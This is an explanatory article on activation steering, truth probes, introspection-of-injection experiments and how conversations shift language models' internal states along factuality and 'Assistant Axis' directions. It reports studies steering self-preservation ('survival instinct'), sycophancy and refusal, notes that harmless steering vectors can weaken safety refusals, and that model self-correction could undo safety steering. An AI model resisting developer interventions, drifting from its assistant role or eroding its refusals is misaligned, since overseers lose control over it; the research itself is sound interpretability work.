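# Can activation steering or harmless text shift a language model's internal states, and how stable does that leave deployed models?

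## What is a model's internal state, and what counts as shifting it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training on an enormous amount of writing sets its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are numbers it computes at each of its layers for every piece of text it processes, and it produces its next word from them. Researchers have found patterns in the activations that track properties such as whether a statement is true. They can also change the activations directly by adding a vector to them while the model runs, which is called activation steering.

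Ordinary text changes the activations too, because the model computes them from the text. If harmless text (no harmful request, no instruction to change behaviour, no hidden trigger) can push a deployed chatbot or coding agent into a different internal state, its behaviour might depend on things that nobody thought to check. Whether this is a real problem depends a lot on what "internal state" and "shift" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

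### One prompt, followed through a model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies this example.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a web tool for looking inside models, shows the prompt as the eleven tokens that Google's small Gemma-2-2B receives: a marker for the start of the text, then "Fact", the colon, and so on up to "is". The model looks up a learned vector for each token. From then on, each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream, which the model updates as it processes the text. In a large model, this vector is several thousand numbers long.

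The vectors then pass through the layers, of which a model has dozens. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay it out, each layer has two blocks. The attention block gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, never from later ones. The feed-forward block works on a single position at a time. Both blocks add their output to the running vector and leave what was there in place, so for layer ℓ at a given position

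$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the attention block's output and $m_\ell$ the feed-forward block's. After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by one more table of weights, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. This is the next-token distribution. The software picks a token from it, appends the token to the text, and the process starts again.

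Only the vector at the last position, the one for "is", feeds that final step, so "Dallas" can affect the answer only because attention carries information from its position to the last one. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "Dallas" features (patterns of activation that they could match to a concept) switched on a group of features for "Texas". Together with features for "capital", these led to "Austin". There was also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" ones weakened, while the features for naming a capital barely changed. Then they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

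Their method gave them satisfying insight into roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they rightly present this as a success.

### The state comes from the text

A model's internal state is the set of activations from which it computes its next token. Attention covers only the current and earlier positions, so the state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The same weights and tokens give the same state, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

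A new conversation therefore uses none of the activations from earlier ones. Some products have memory features, but these typically add saved notes to the new conversation, and the model processes those notes like any other text.

Services store activations temporarily to avoid recomputing them, and storing them amounts to storing the conversation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) ran 100 20-token prompts through the small model GPT-2 and recovered every token from the activations at one layer, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt (*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*).

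Neither activation steering nor prompt text changes a model's weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) contrasts in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from its prompt, with in-weights learning, where training adjusts the weights. A model can follow a new labelling scheme after a hundred examples in the prompt, but it reverts to its earlier behaviour when the examples are removed.

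### Directions, projections and probes

An activation is a list of several thousand numbers that nobody can interpret just by looking. Researchers usually pick a direction, meaning a vector that tracks some property, and measure how far the activation lies along it. This measurement is a single number called the projection.

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the activation be h = (2, 1) and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The direction has length one, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The projection of h on v is

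$$h \cdot v = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.0$$

The simplest way to find a direction is difference in means. Researchers collect two sets of texts that differ in the property, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. If true statements average (4, 5) and false ones average (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average true statement has a projection of 6.4 onto v, and the average false one has a projection of 1.4.

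A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to decide from the activations whether the property is present. With the numbers above, a crude probe could put its cut-off halfway, at 3.9, and classify h, at 2.0, as false. Real probes mostly use logistic regression, which learns both the direction and the cut-off. For example, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, wrote yes/no questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half with "no". They recorded the residual stream as the model processed the answer, trained the probe on 90 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest.

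A probe's good test score can still be misleading. A flexible enough probe may learn the task itself, so a common check is to shuffle the labels and see whether the probe does just as well. Ferrando and colleagues also stress that even a highly accurate probe shows only that activations correlate with a property, and the model may not use that information when it computes its output.

### Three claims that sound alike

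"This text shifts the model's internal state" can mean any of three things:

1. The text gives different activations from some other text.
2. The difference lies along a meaningful direction, and is larger than the difference that comparable control texts produce.
3. The difference causes the model to behave differently on an unrelated task.

Claim 1 is trivially true, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved a version of it. Roughly, they argue that activations vary so smoothly with the weights (they are "real-analytic" functions of them) that the final vectors of two different prompts coincide either for every setting of the weights or only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw will never hit. It is easy to construct one setting where the vectors differ, which rules out the first case. Training starts from random weights, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not move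 them into the exceptional set. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no counterexamples. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the closest pair in the last layer were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a match was 0.000001. Even an extra comma shifts the internal state in this sense, so showing that harmless text does so tells us nothing new.

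Claim 2 takes work to establish. If some added text moves the same h = (2, 1) to (2.8, 0.4), the activation has travelled a distance of exactly 1, but its projection on v is still 2.0. If v tracks truth, nothing relevant has changed. If a soothing passage instead raised the projection by 0.4, that would suggest its content mattered, provided that passages of the same length and format about bridge maintenance left the projection unchanged. If those passages raised it by 0.3 to 0.5, the soothing passage's effect could be due to the longer prompt, since many things change when a prompt gets longer.

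The direction also has to represent what its label describes, and this is easy to get wrong. Lampinen and colleagues found a "factuality" direction in Google's Gemma 3 that cleanly separated right from wrong answers to basic science questions. They then added a short exchange before the questions, in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the assistant starts giving reversed answers. The wrong answers now lay further along the "factual" direction than the right ones. A plausible explanation is that the direction had tracked the answer the context called for, which is usually the true one. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data for their later experiments.

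*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem. Probes trained on one kind of truth (facts, definitions, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the others. But when the model had changed its answer to agree with the user, the same probes scored about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on all the domains at once worked everywhere, so a general direction exists that the narrower probes missed.

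Claim 3 is causal, so testing it requires an intervention. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a clean one. It adds the truth direction to a false statement's activations, scaled so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one, and checks whether the model now labels the statement true. The effect is scored so that 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones.

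Claim 2 can hold where claim 3 fails, as Ying and colleagues found when they steered a Llama model along their directions. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured how much more likely the model was to give the right answer than a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along most of the single-domain directions helped, raising the odds of right over wrong by about 5 percent on average. Steering along the general direction, which tracked truth well across domains, lowered them by about 7 percent. The effects are small, and they suspect that the test favoured the domain-specific directions because it asked only about facts. Still, the direction that a probe reads best is not necessarily the one that drives the output.

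The words "on an unrelated task" in claim 3 also matter, because text should affect the tasks it relates to. A model that reads about Oakland should answer "Sacramento", and one that reads a sad story should be able to continue it sadly. The concern is an irrelevant passage that changes how the model reviews code or estimates a dose.

Even then, the text might shift the projection without that shift causing the change in behaviour. Researchers can test this by leaving the text in place, undoing the shift in the activations, and checking whether the old behaviour returns. Few studies of text run this test, so a result about text often supports claim 2, or the behavioural half of claim 3, without linking the two.

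### Three kinds of stability

A model's weights are stable if their values stay the same over time. Anyone can check this for a downloaded model by comparing files. Processing text never changes the weights, however long the conversation.

A model's behaviour is stable across contexts if, with the same weights, it handles a given task equally well after a legal contract, a long argument or no text at all. Opposite day is an extreme case of instability, in which a few lines of text reverse the model's answers. Most of the research on internal states is relevant to this kind of stability, including work on the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from the other characters it can play.

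A deployed model can also change over time. It consists of weights, a system prompt (text that the vendor places ahead of every conversation), settings, filters and serving software, and the vendor can change any of these without renaming the product. A user who gets worse answers this week may be dealing with new weights, a new system prompt or just a longer conversation, and cannot tell which from the answers alone.

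We can test a model's stability across contexts by asking the same question after different texts on the same day, and the service's stability over time by sending identical text on different dates. Both tests need many repetitions because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. A model can pass one test and fail the other, and unchanged weights don't guarantee that it will pass either.

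### Open and closed models as evidence

Almost everything that outsiders know about internal states comes from open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one, run it, record every activation and alter any of them mid-computation. The activations of a closed model such as Claude or GPT stay on the vendor's computers, so outsiders see only the text it returns and sometimes a few token probabilities. They can show that a harmless passage changes the model's answers on an unrelated task, but not which direction the activations moved in or whether they moved more than they would have for a control text.

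Vendors occasionally publish what they find inside their own models, as in the Dallas study. Outsiders cannot rerun that study on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can check whether the same thing happens in other models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the city-to-capital study on Llama 3.1 8B with a different method. They found small sets of neurons that carry the step from city to state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer. Anthropic has also released tools that let anyone trace and alter the internals of certain open-weight models. A joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reports that several groups have rebuilt the tracing method and reproduced many of the original findings. These replications used small models, and the mechanisms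 they found were often less striking than those in Haiku.

So applying findings from open models to closed ones is an inference. It is fairly safe for the basic mechanisms, since these models share the same general design. It is much weaker for how far a given text shifts a given model, because that depends on training, which differs between vendors and is largely undisclosed. Even an open-weight model may behave differently in a company's service, with its own system prompt and filters, than in the version researchers download.

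## Can adding a vector to the activations change what a model does?

Activation steering is the most direct test of whether a shift in a model's internal state affects its output. A researcher adds a vector to the activations and keeps the input text the same, so any change in the output must come from the vector. Steering can clearly change what a model writes, but its reliability and side effects vary more across models and behaviours than early demonstrations suggested.

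### The procedure

Suppose we want to make a chatbot more willing to accept changes to itself. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, started from two-option questions, for example whether the model consents to a change that would have it use more slang. They ran each question through Llama 2 Chat, an older open model from Meta, twice: once with the letter of the "yes" answer at the end and once with the letter of the "no" answer. They recorded the activation at that letter, subtracted "no" from "yes", and averaged over all N questions:

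$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{yes}} - a_i^{\text{no}}\right)$$

This method also takes a difference in means, but it uses matched pairs. The two versions of each question differ only in the final letter, so their shared topic and wording cancel out.

It remains to choose a layer and a strength. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effect around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model. While the model writes its answer, the software adds the vector to the residual stream at that layer, at each token after the user's prompt:

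$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here λ is the strength, and a negative λ pushes the other way. The later layers then compute from h' instead of h.

In the two-dimensional example, h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 2,

$$h' = (2, 1) + 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6)$$

and the projection on v rises from 2.0 to 3.2 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 4.0. Because v has length one, the projection always rises by exactly λ. The crude truth probe with its cut-off at 3.9 would now classify the activation as true, although nobody touched the text. (Strengths in different papers aren't comparable, since some researchers scale the vector to length one first and others don't.)

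The table shows the effect on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Each number is the average probability the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour, on 50 questions not used to build the vector.

| Behaviour | λ = −1 | No steering | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
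| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Six of the seven behaviours tested shifted as intended, both when the vector was added and when it was subtracted. The exception was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, where adding the vector lowered the score slightly. In free text from the smaller model, though, a sycophancy vector worked as intended. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model generated a reply praising the idea with the vector added, and a warning about sugar and fat with the vector subtracted.

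Steering also adds to the effect of instructions. A system prompt that encouraged the model to accept changes raised the value in the first row from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93.

### From word pairs to trait vectors

A few months earlier, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, had shown that a single pair of prompts can be enough to make a steering vector. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference while a model continued the phrase "I hate you because". The model, which had produced an insult without steering, now wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90 percent of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, against about 2 percent without it. But vectors from single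 pairs were noisy and did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts, which is why Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. Between the two papers, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named the wider programme and applied it to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that decomposes activations into a large dictionary of patterns, few of which are active at once. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a feature that became active whenever the model processed a mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024, two days after the paper came out, Anthropic let the public chat with a steered version of Claude in which this feature was turned up. Willison (2024), in *Golden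 Gate Claude*, asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

The main changes since then are in how researchers get the vectors and what they use them for. Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, from 2025, automates the extraction, so a written definition of a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, is enough to produce a vector for it. Anthropic proposes using these vectors to monitor a model's character as well as to change it. Steering a trained model away from a bad trait worked, but a companion post, also called *Persona vectors*, reports that it made the model less intelligent. The researchers then tried steering *towards* the bad trait during training. If the vector already supplies the trait, the training examples put less pressure on the weights to produce it, and the developers can remove the vector afterwards. According to The Decoder's *Persona vectors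 allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*, this caused little or no drop in scores on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

Adding a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of its starting point. With λ = 2, an activation with a projection of 2.0 moves to 4.0, and one at 6.0 moves to 8.0. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall et al., 2024) describes this as a major limitation of contrastive addition and proposes removing the component along the direction, then adding back a set amount. Activation capping, a later variant, corrects an activation only when its projection leaves a set range.

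### What else moves

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared five steering methods on three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered for one goal at a time (less hallucination, less bias, or more compliance with harmful requests) and then tested the models on 17 datasets, most of them unrelated to that goal.

Which method worked depended on the model and the goal. One method, which uses the direction in which contrasting activations vary most, reduced hallucination overall in Llama but increased it in Gemma. For invented facts, two of the methods improved Llama's accuracy by 50 percent, while Gemma and Qwen changed little under any method. The two methods that did best on bias and harmfulness both delete the activations' component along the steering direction instead of simply adding a fixed amount.

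To score the side effects, they compared each unrelated dataset's result before and after steering:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset d and n is the number of datasets outside the goal. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations for no reason, moved a lot whatever the goal was, and so did moral and political judgements. The most affected category moved by over 10 percent in Llama and by around 5 percent in the other two models. In the worst single case, social behaviour got 76 percent worse. Steering against hallucination even shifted answers to political questions, to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama.

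Reasoning scores moved by less than 2 percent. The usual check for side effects is a knowledge or reasoning test, so older studies could have missed other changes. Panickssery and colleagues found no significant effect on MMLU, for example, but steering could still have greatly changed how the model treats its users.

Steering one property can change others because some of their directions overlap. Let w = (0, 1) be a direction that tracks another property. Its overlap with v is v · w = 0.8, so adding 2v raises the projection on w by 1.6, from 1.0 to 2.6. The same happens, to varying degrees, with every direction that isn't at right angles to v, and nobody has a complete list of those. Later layers also combine directions in nonlinear ways, so steering may affect a property even if its direction is at right angles to v at the layer where v is added. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports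 that vectors built for harmless aims, such as more truthful answers, can also weaken the refusals a model learned in safety training.

Siu and colleagues tested only small models, and it's unclear how far their numbers apply to larger ones. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that contrastive addition had less effect in the larger models. The side effects might shrink too, or people might compensate by steering more strongly, which has its own problems.

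### Why strong steering breaks the text

If λ is high enough, the model stops making sense and often repeats itself. Panickssery and colleagues saw the quality of free text fall at larger multipliers, so they limited the range they tested.

A good part of the explanation is probably that the model rescales the residual vector to a standard length before each block. In the example, h has a component of 2.0 along v and a component of 1.0 at right angles to it, and steering increases only the former. The ratio of the right-angle component to the length of the whole vector falls from 0.45 at λ = 0 to 0.24 at λ = 2 and 0.05 at λ = 20. After rescaling, a strong steering vector therefore leaves almost nothing of the other information, which in a real model includes the user's question, the grammar of the current sentence and the words the model has just written. The later layers also learned to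 work with the activations that occur in training, which don't resemble these lopsided vectors. Ali and colleagues added their vector just before a normalisation step to keep the lengths normal and avoid breaking the model.

Steering does more damage during generation, because each bad token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, and the software adds the same vector again at every step. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that steering the generated tokens made most of their models produce unintelligible text, so they steered only the prompt for those models.

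### Do models notice?

If a model could notice that something had changed its activations, it might report the change or correct for it. "Notice" here means only that the model's answers distinguish trials with an added vector from trials without one, whether or not the model experiences anything.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's models can detect a vector added to their activations. Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. For each of 50 words, such as "bread", Lindsey took the activations for that word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the model's activations while it answered. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials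 with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. The successful reports came before the model had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

Lindsey checked several more mundane explanations. The same vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions where the right answer was "no", which suggests that injection does not simply make the model say "yes" to anything. The detection rate was still 18 percent when the prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, which is evidence against the model claiming a detection just to mention the word. The model detected random vectors less often, only 9 in 100 even at a much higher strength.

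The results depended heavily on the prompt, however. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the set-up, "yes" answers rose from 20 to 42 percent under injection, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested real detection. Users of a deployed model don't normally tell it that someone may be editing its activations.

Several groups repeated the experiment on open models in 2026. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 percent of coherent answers and Llama in 4 to 32 percent, and neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen control trials. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that Gemma 3 27B also detected injections without false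 alarms, but the version without post-training claimed an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, whose developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training, the ability first appeared with preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

So the effect is real in the sense that it replicates. What it amounts to is less clear.

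In small models, apparent detection of an injected thought may be only a bias towards "yes". Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, steered Llama-3.1-8B and asked it either whether it detected an injected thought or something absurd, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Steering pushed the model towards "yes" equally on both questions, with a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength. They then asked which of five sentences contained the injection, a question that a bias towards "yes" cannot help answer. At the best setting, the model was right about 88 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. With ten sentences, its average accuracy across all settings was 16.8 percent, compared with 10 percent by chance, so the ability exists but only in a narrow range.

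The yes-bias persists in larger models but explains less. Under strong injection, Qwen3-235B claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers Lederman and Mahowald trust most, it still reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of those claims. Macar and colleagues argue against a single "yes" direction on the grounds that, if there were one, adding a vector and adding its exact opposite could not both trigger a detection. For pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, both did in 23 percent of cases.

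Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something happened and then guess what it was. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" three times out of four, regardless of which word was injected. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and right ones came later, after as many as 43 words on average. When the experimenters stopped steering at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often. This suggests that continued steering makes the model say the word even if it hasn't identified the concept. Macar and colleagues likewise traced detection and naming to largely separate mechanisms.

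Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, removed the vector, and then asked the model about the injected concept. The model could often pick the concept from a list of nine. It was nearly always right about "programming" but never identified "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering makes a word more likely to come up, and that this design cannot distinguish that effect from recognition.

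*Latent Introspection* also shows how much the answer depends on the surrounding text. By default, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. After a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability was 39.9 percent with injection and 0.8 percent without it. In both cases, the middle layers carried a strong signal that faded just before the output. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the same document reduced detection accuracy from 75 to 38 percent.

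Singh and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that the models react to anything irregular. They added a condition without steering, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only choices were "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often labelled these trials as injections. When the models could also answer that the text had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

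Irregularity detection fits most of these results, including the apples. If that explanation is right, a model's report is weak evidence of whether text or a vector caused the disturbance. Most injections also produce no report.

### Recovery in mid-answer

A model might also correct for steering without being asked about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while turning up a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

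Such recovery is rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of its steered answers and gave a better answer than its first attempt in 3.8 percent. The four smaller models improved in under 1 percent. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The count covers only explicit restarts, so it misses answers that return to the subject without comment. Recovery occurred only at moderate steering strengths, since stronger steering again ended in repetition.

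McKenzie and colleagues found that when a steered model restarts an off-topic answer, it is mostly reacting to its own text rather than detecting the vector. They took the off-topic openings that steering had produced and gave them to the same model without steering. It restarted 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, against 2 to 3 percent in the matched steered runs, and about 95 percent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the vector mainly makes restarts rarer and corrections less successful.

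It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after the restart, because the vector is still added at every token. The model may stay on topic simply because its recent text is on topic. To check, the researchers scored steered continuations. The average score was 8.7 with no opening text, 30.4 after on-topic text as long as the model's own correction, and 54.5 after the correction itself. On-topic text thus accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the correction's particular wording or from some internal mechanism. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction cut restarts by a quarter, which gives some support to the idea of an internal mechanism.

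An instruction had a much larger effect. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, and successful recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. Such recovery could help a model withstand tampering, but it could also undo steering that a developer added for safety.

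## How far do ordinary conversations move internal states?

In an ordinary conversation, no one adds a steering vector, so the activations change only as the text grows. Everything the user and the model have written so far can affect the next answer. Two studies from January 2026 measured how far this moves a model along a meaningful direction, one tracking factual accuracy and the other the model's character as an assistant. Both found large shifts within a few turns, but only in some conversations and, for factual accuracy, only on some questions.

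### Facts that change sides

Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and their balanced sets of yes/no questions. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the subject of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has subjective conscious experiences (qualia).

They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its answer and once with "No", so that the factuality probe could score both answers, whichever one the model would have chosen. The margin score compares the two:

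$$\text{margin} = \sum_{i}\left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

Here φ is the probe's score, which is higher when the activation looks more "factual", $a_i^{+}$ is the right answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the wrong one. If the probe gives the right answer 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If those scores become −1 and 2 after a conversation, the question adds −3. A negative total means that the probe now scores wrong answers higher than right ones on average.

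The probe's training data included the "opposite day" examples, which cut Gemma's accuracy on general facts from 99 to 11.8 percent. This makes it less likely that a later flip along the probe's direction only reflects the model following an instruction to answer wrongly.

They then tested two scripted conversations. One was an exchange about AI consciousness from an earlier paper. The other was a role play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The researchers inserted the model's replies as though Gemma had written them, and asked their questions at different points in each conversation.

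The margin for generic questions stayed roughly where it was. For questions on the conversation's own topic, it turned negative in both cases, and the model's accuracy fell too:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness script | After chakras script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
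| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The second row covers questions such as whether the model is a large language model. The fall in this row after the chakras script suggests that the effect spreads to questions related to the script's topic, which makes sense because the model calls itself a god in that script. The chakras result is clearer evidence than the qualia result, because the right answer to a question about qualia is open to dispute.

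Who wrote the model's lines made little difference. When the researchers reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the margin flipped in much the same way. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was arguing.

Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly moved when the model wrote a requested science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a language model, also named Gemma, becoming conscious moved it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. So the subject matter alone does not explain the flip. It seems to matter whether the text casts the model as a speaker who holds the view, so Lampinen and colleagues favour role-playing over a change of belief as the explanation.

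The result for ordinary topics rests on one model family and a handful of rather odd conversations. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker version of the effect, and the 4-billion one showed little change, perhaps because it is generally worse at using long context. Outside the Gemma family, the researchers could repeat only the opposite-day test. Qwen3 14B got 52.2 percent of the consciousness questions right with no conversation, which is close to guessing, so there was nothing to flip. And because the probe reads activations after the answer is in the text, it can't show that the flip caused the model's answers.

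In a separate experiment, the researchers steered the model along a direction found at the token before the answer. With no conversation, this pushed the model towards treating every question as factual. After the chakras script, the same push made it treat more questions as false, but after the consciousness script it worked as it had with no conversation. So a steering vector tested on short prompts may have the opposite effect in a long chat, and a successful test in one long chat doesn't rule this out in another. Projections are also hard to interpret when they change during a conversation, because the model's state may have moved or the direction may have stopped tracking the same property.

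### 275 characters and one direction

A model that gets chakras wrong after a conversation about them is a limited problem, but a change in its general character could affect any task. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers first listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and combined each prompt with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. They used questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Another language model judged whether each answer was fully, partly or not at all in role, and the researchers discarded the answers that were not in role. They then averaged the activations over all tokens of each role's remaining answers to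 get a vector for that role.

They also asked the same questions with no role, using either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". This gave a vector for the default assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference between that vector and the average of the R roles that the model fully played:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

The Assistant Axis is another difference in means, with many characters on one side and one on the other. Taking a difference in means always produces some direction, so the axis needs independent support. Lu and colleagues found it by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the role vectors alone. The strongest component ran from bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other, and it ordered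 the roles almost identically in all three models. The default assistant, which was not used to find the component, lay almost at its edge but somewhere in the middle of the other leading components. The strongest component also points in a similar direction to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 would mean the same direction.

Steering along the axis changes behaviour. When a system prompt assigned Qwen the role of a debugger, its reply still gave its name as Qwen. When its activations were steered away from the assistant end, its reply gave the name Alex Carter and described a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply with prompts that assign them a harmful persona.

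Even together, however, the components of this "persona space" account for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations across ordinary chat answers. Most of the rest probably reflects the answers' topic and wording. Activations can therefore change a lot in other directions while their projection on the Assistant Axis stays stable.

### Which conversations leave the default

Lu and colleagues simulated four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. Another AI model played the user. For each kind, they wrote five user characters with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations per kind, each up to 15 turns long. The model under study had no system prompt. They averaged its activations over each reply and projected each average onto the axis.

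In coding and writing conversations, the projection moved slightly but stayed in the range typical of the default assistant. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, it fell much further. This happened in all three models, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

The researchers also grouped individual user messages by meaning to see which ones preceded the highest and lowest projections. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, practical instructions and edits kept the model near its default. Low projections followed messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its existence feels like, or disclosed emotional distress. Requests to write in a particular literary voice also preceded low projections, so not all writing help keeps the model near its default.

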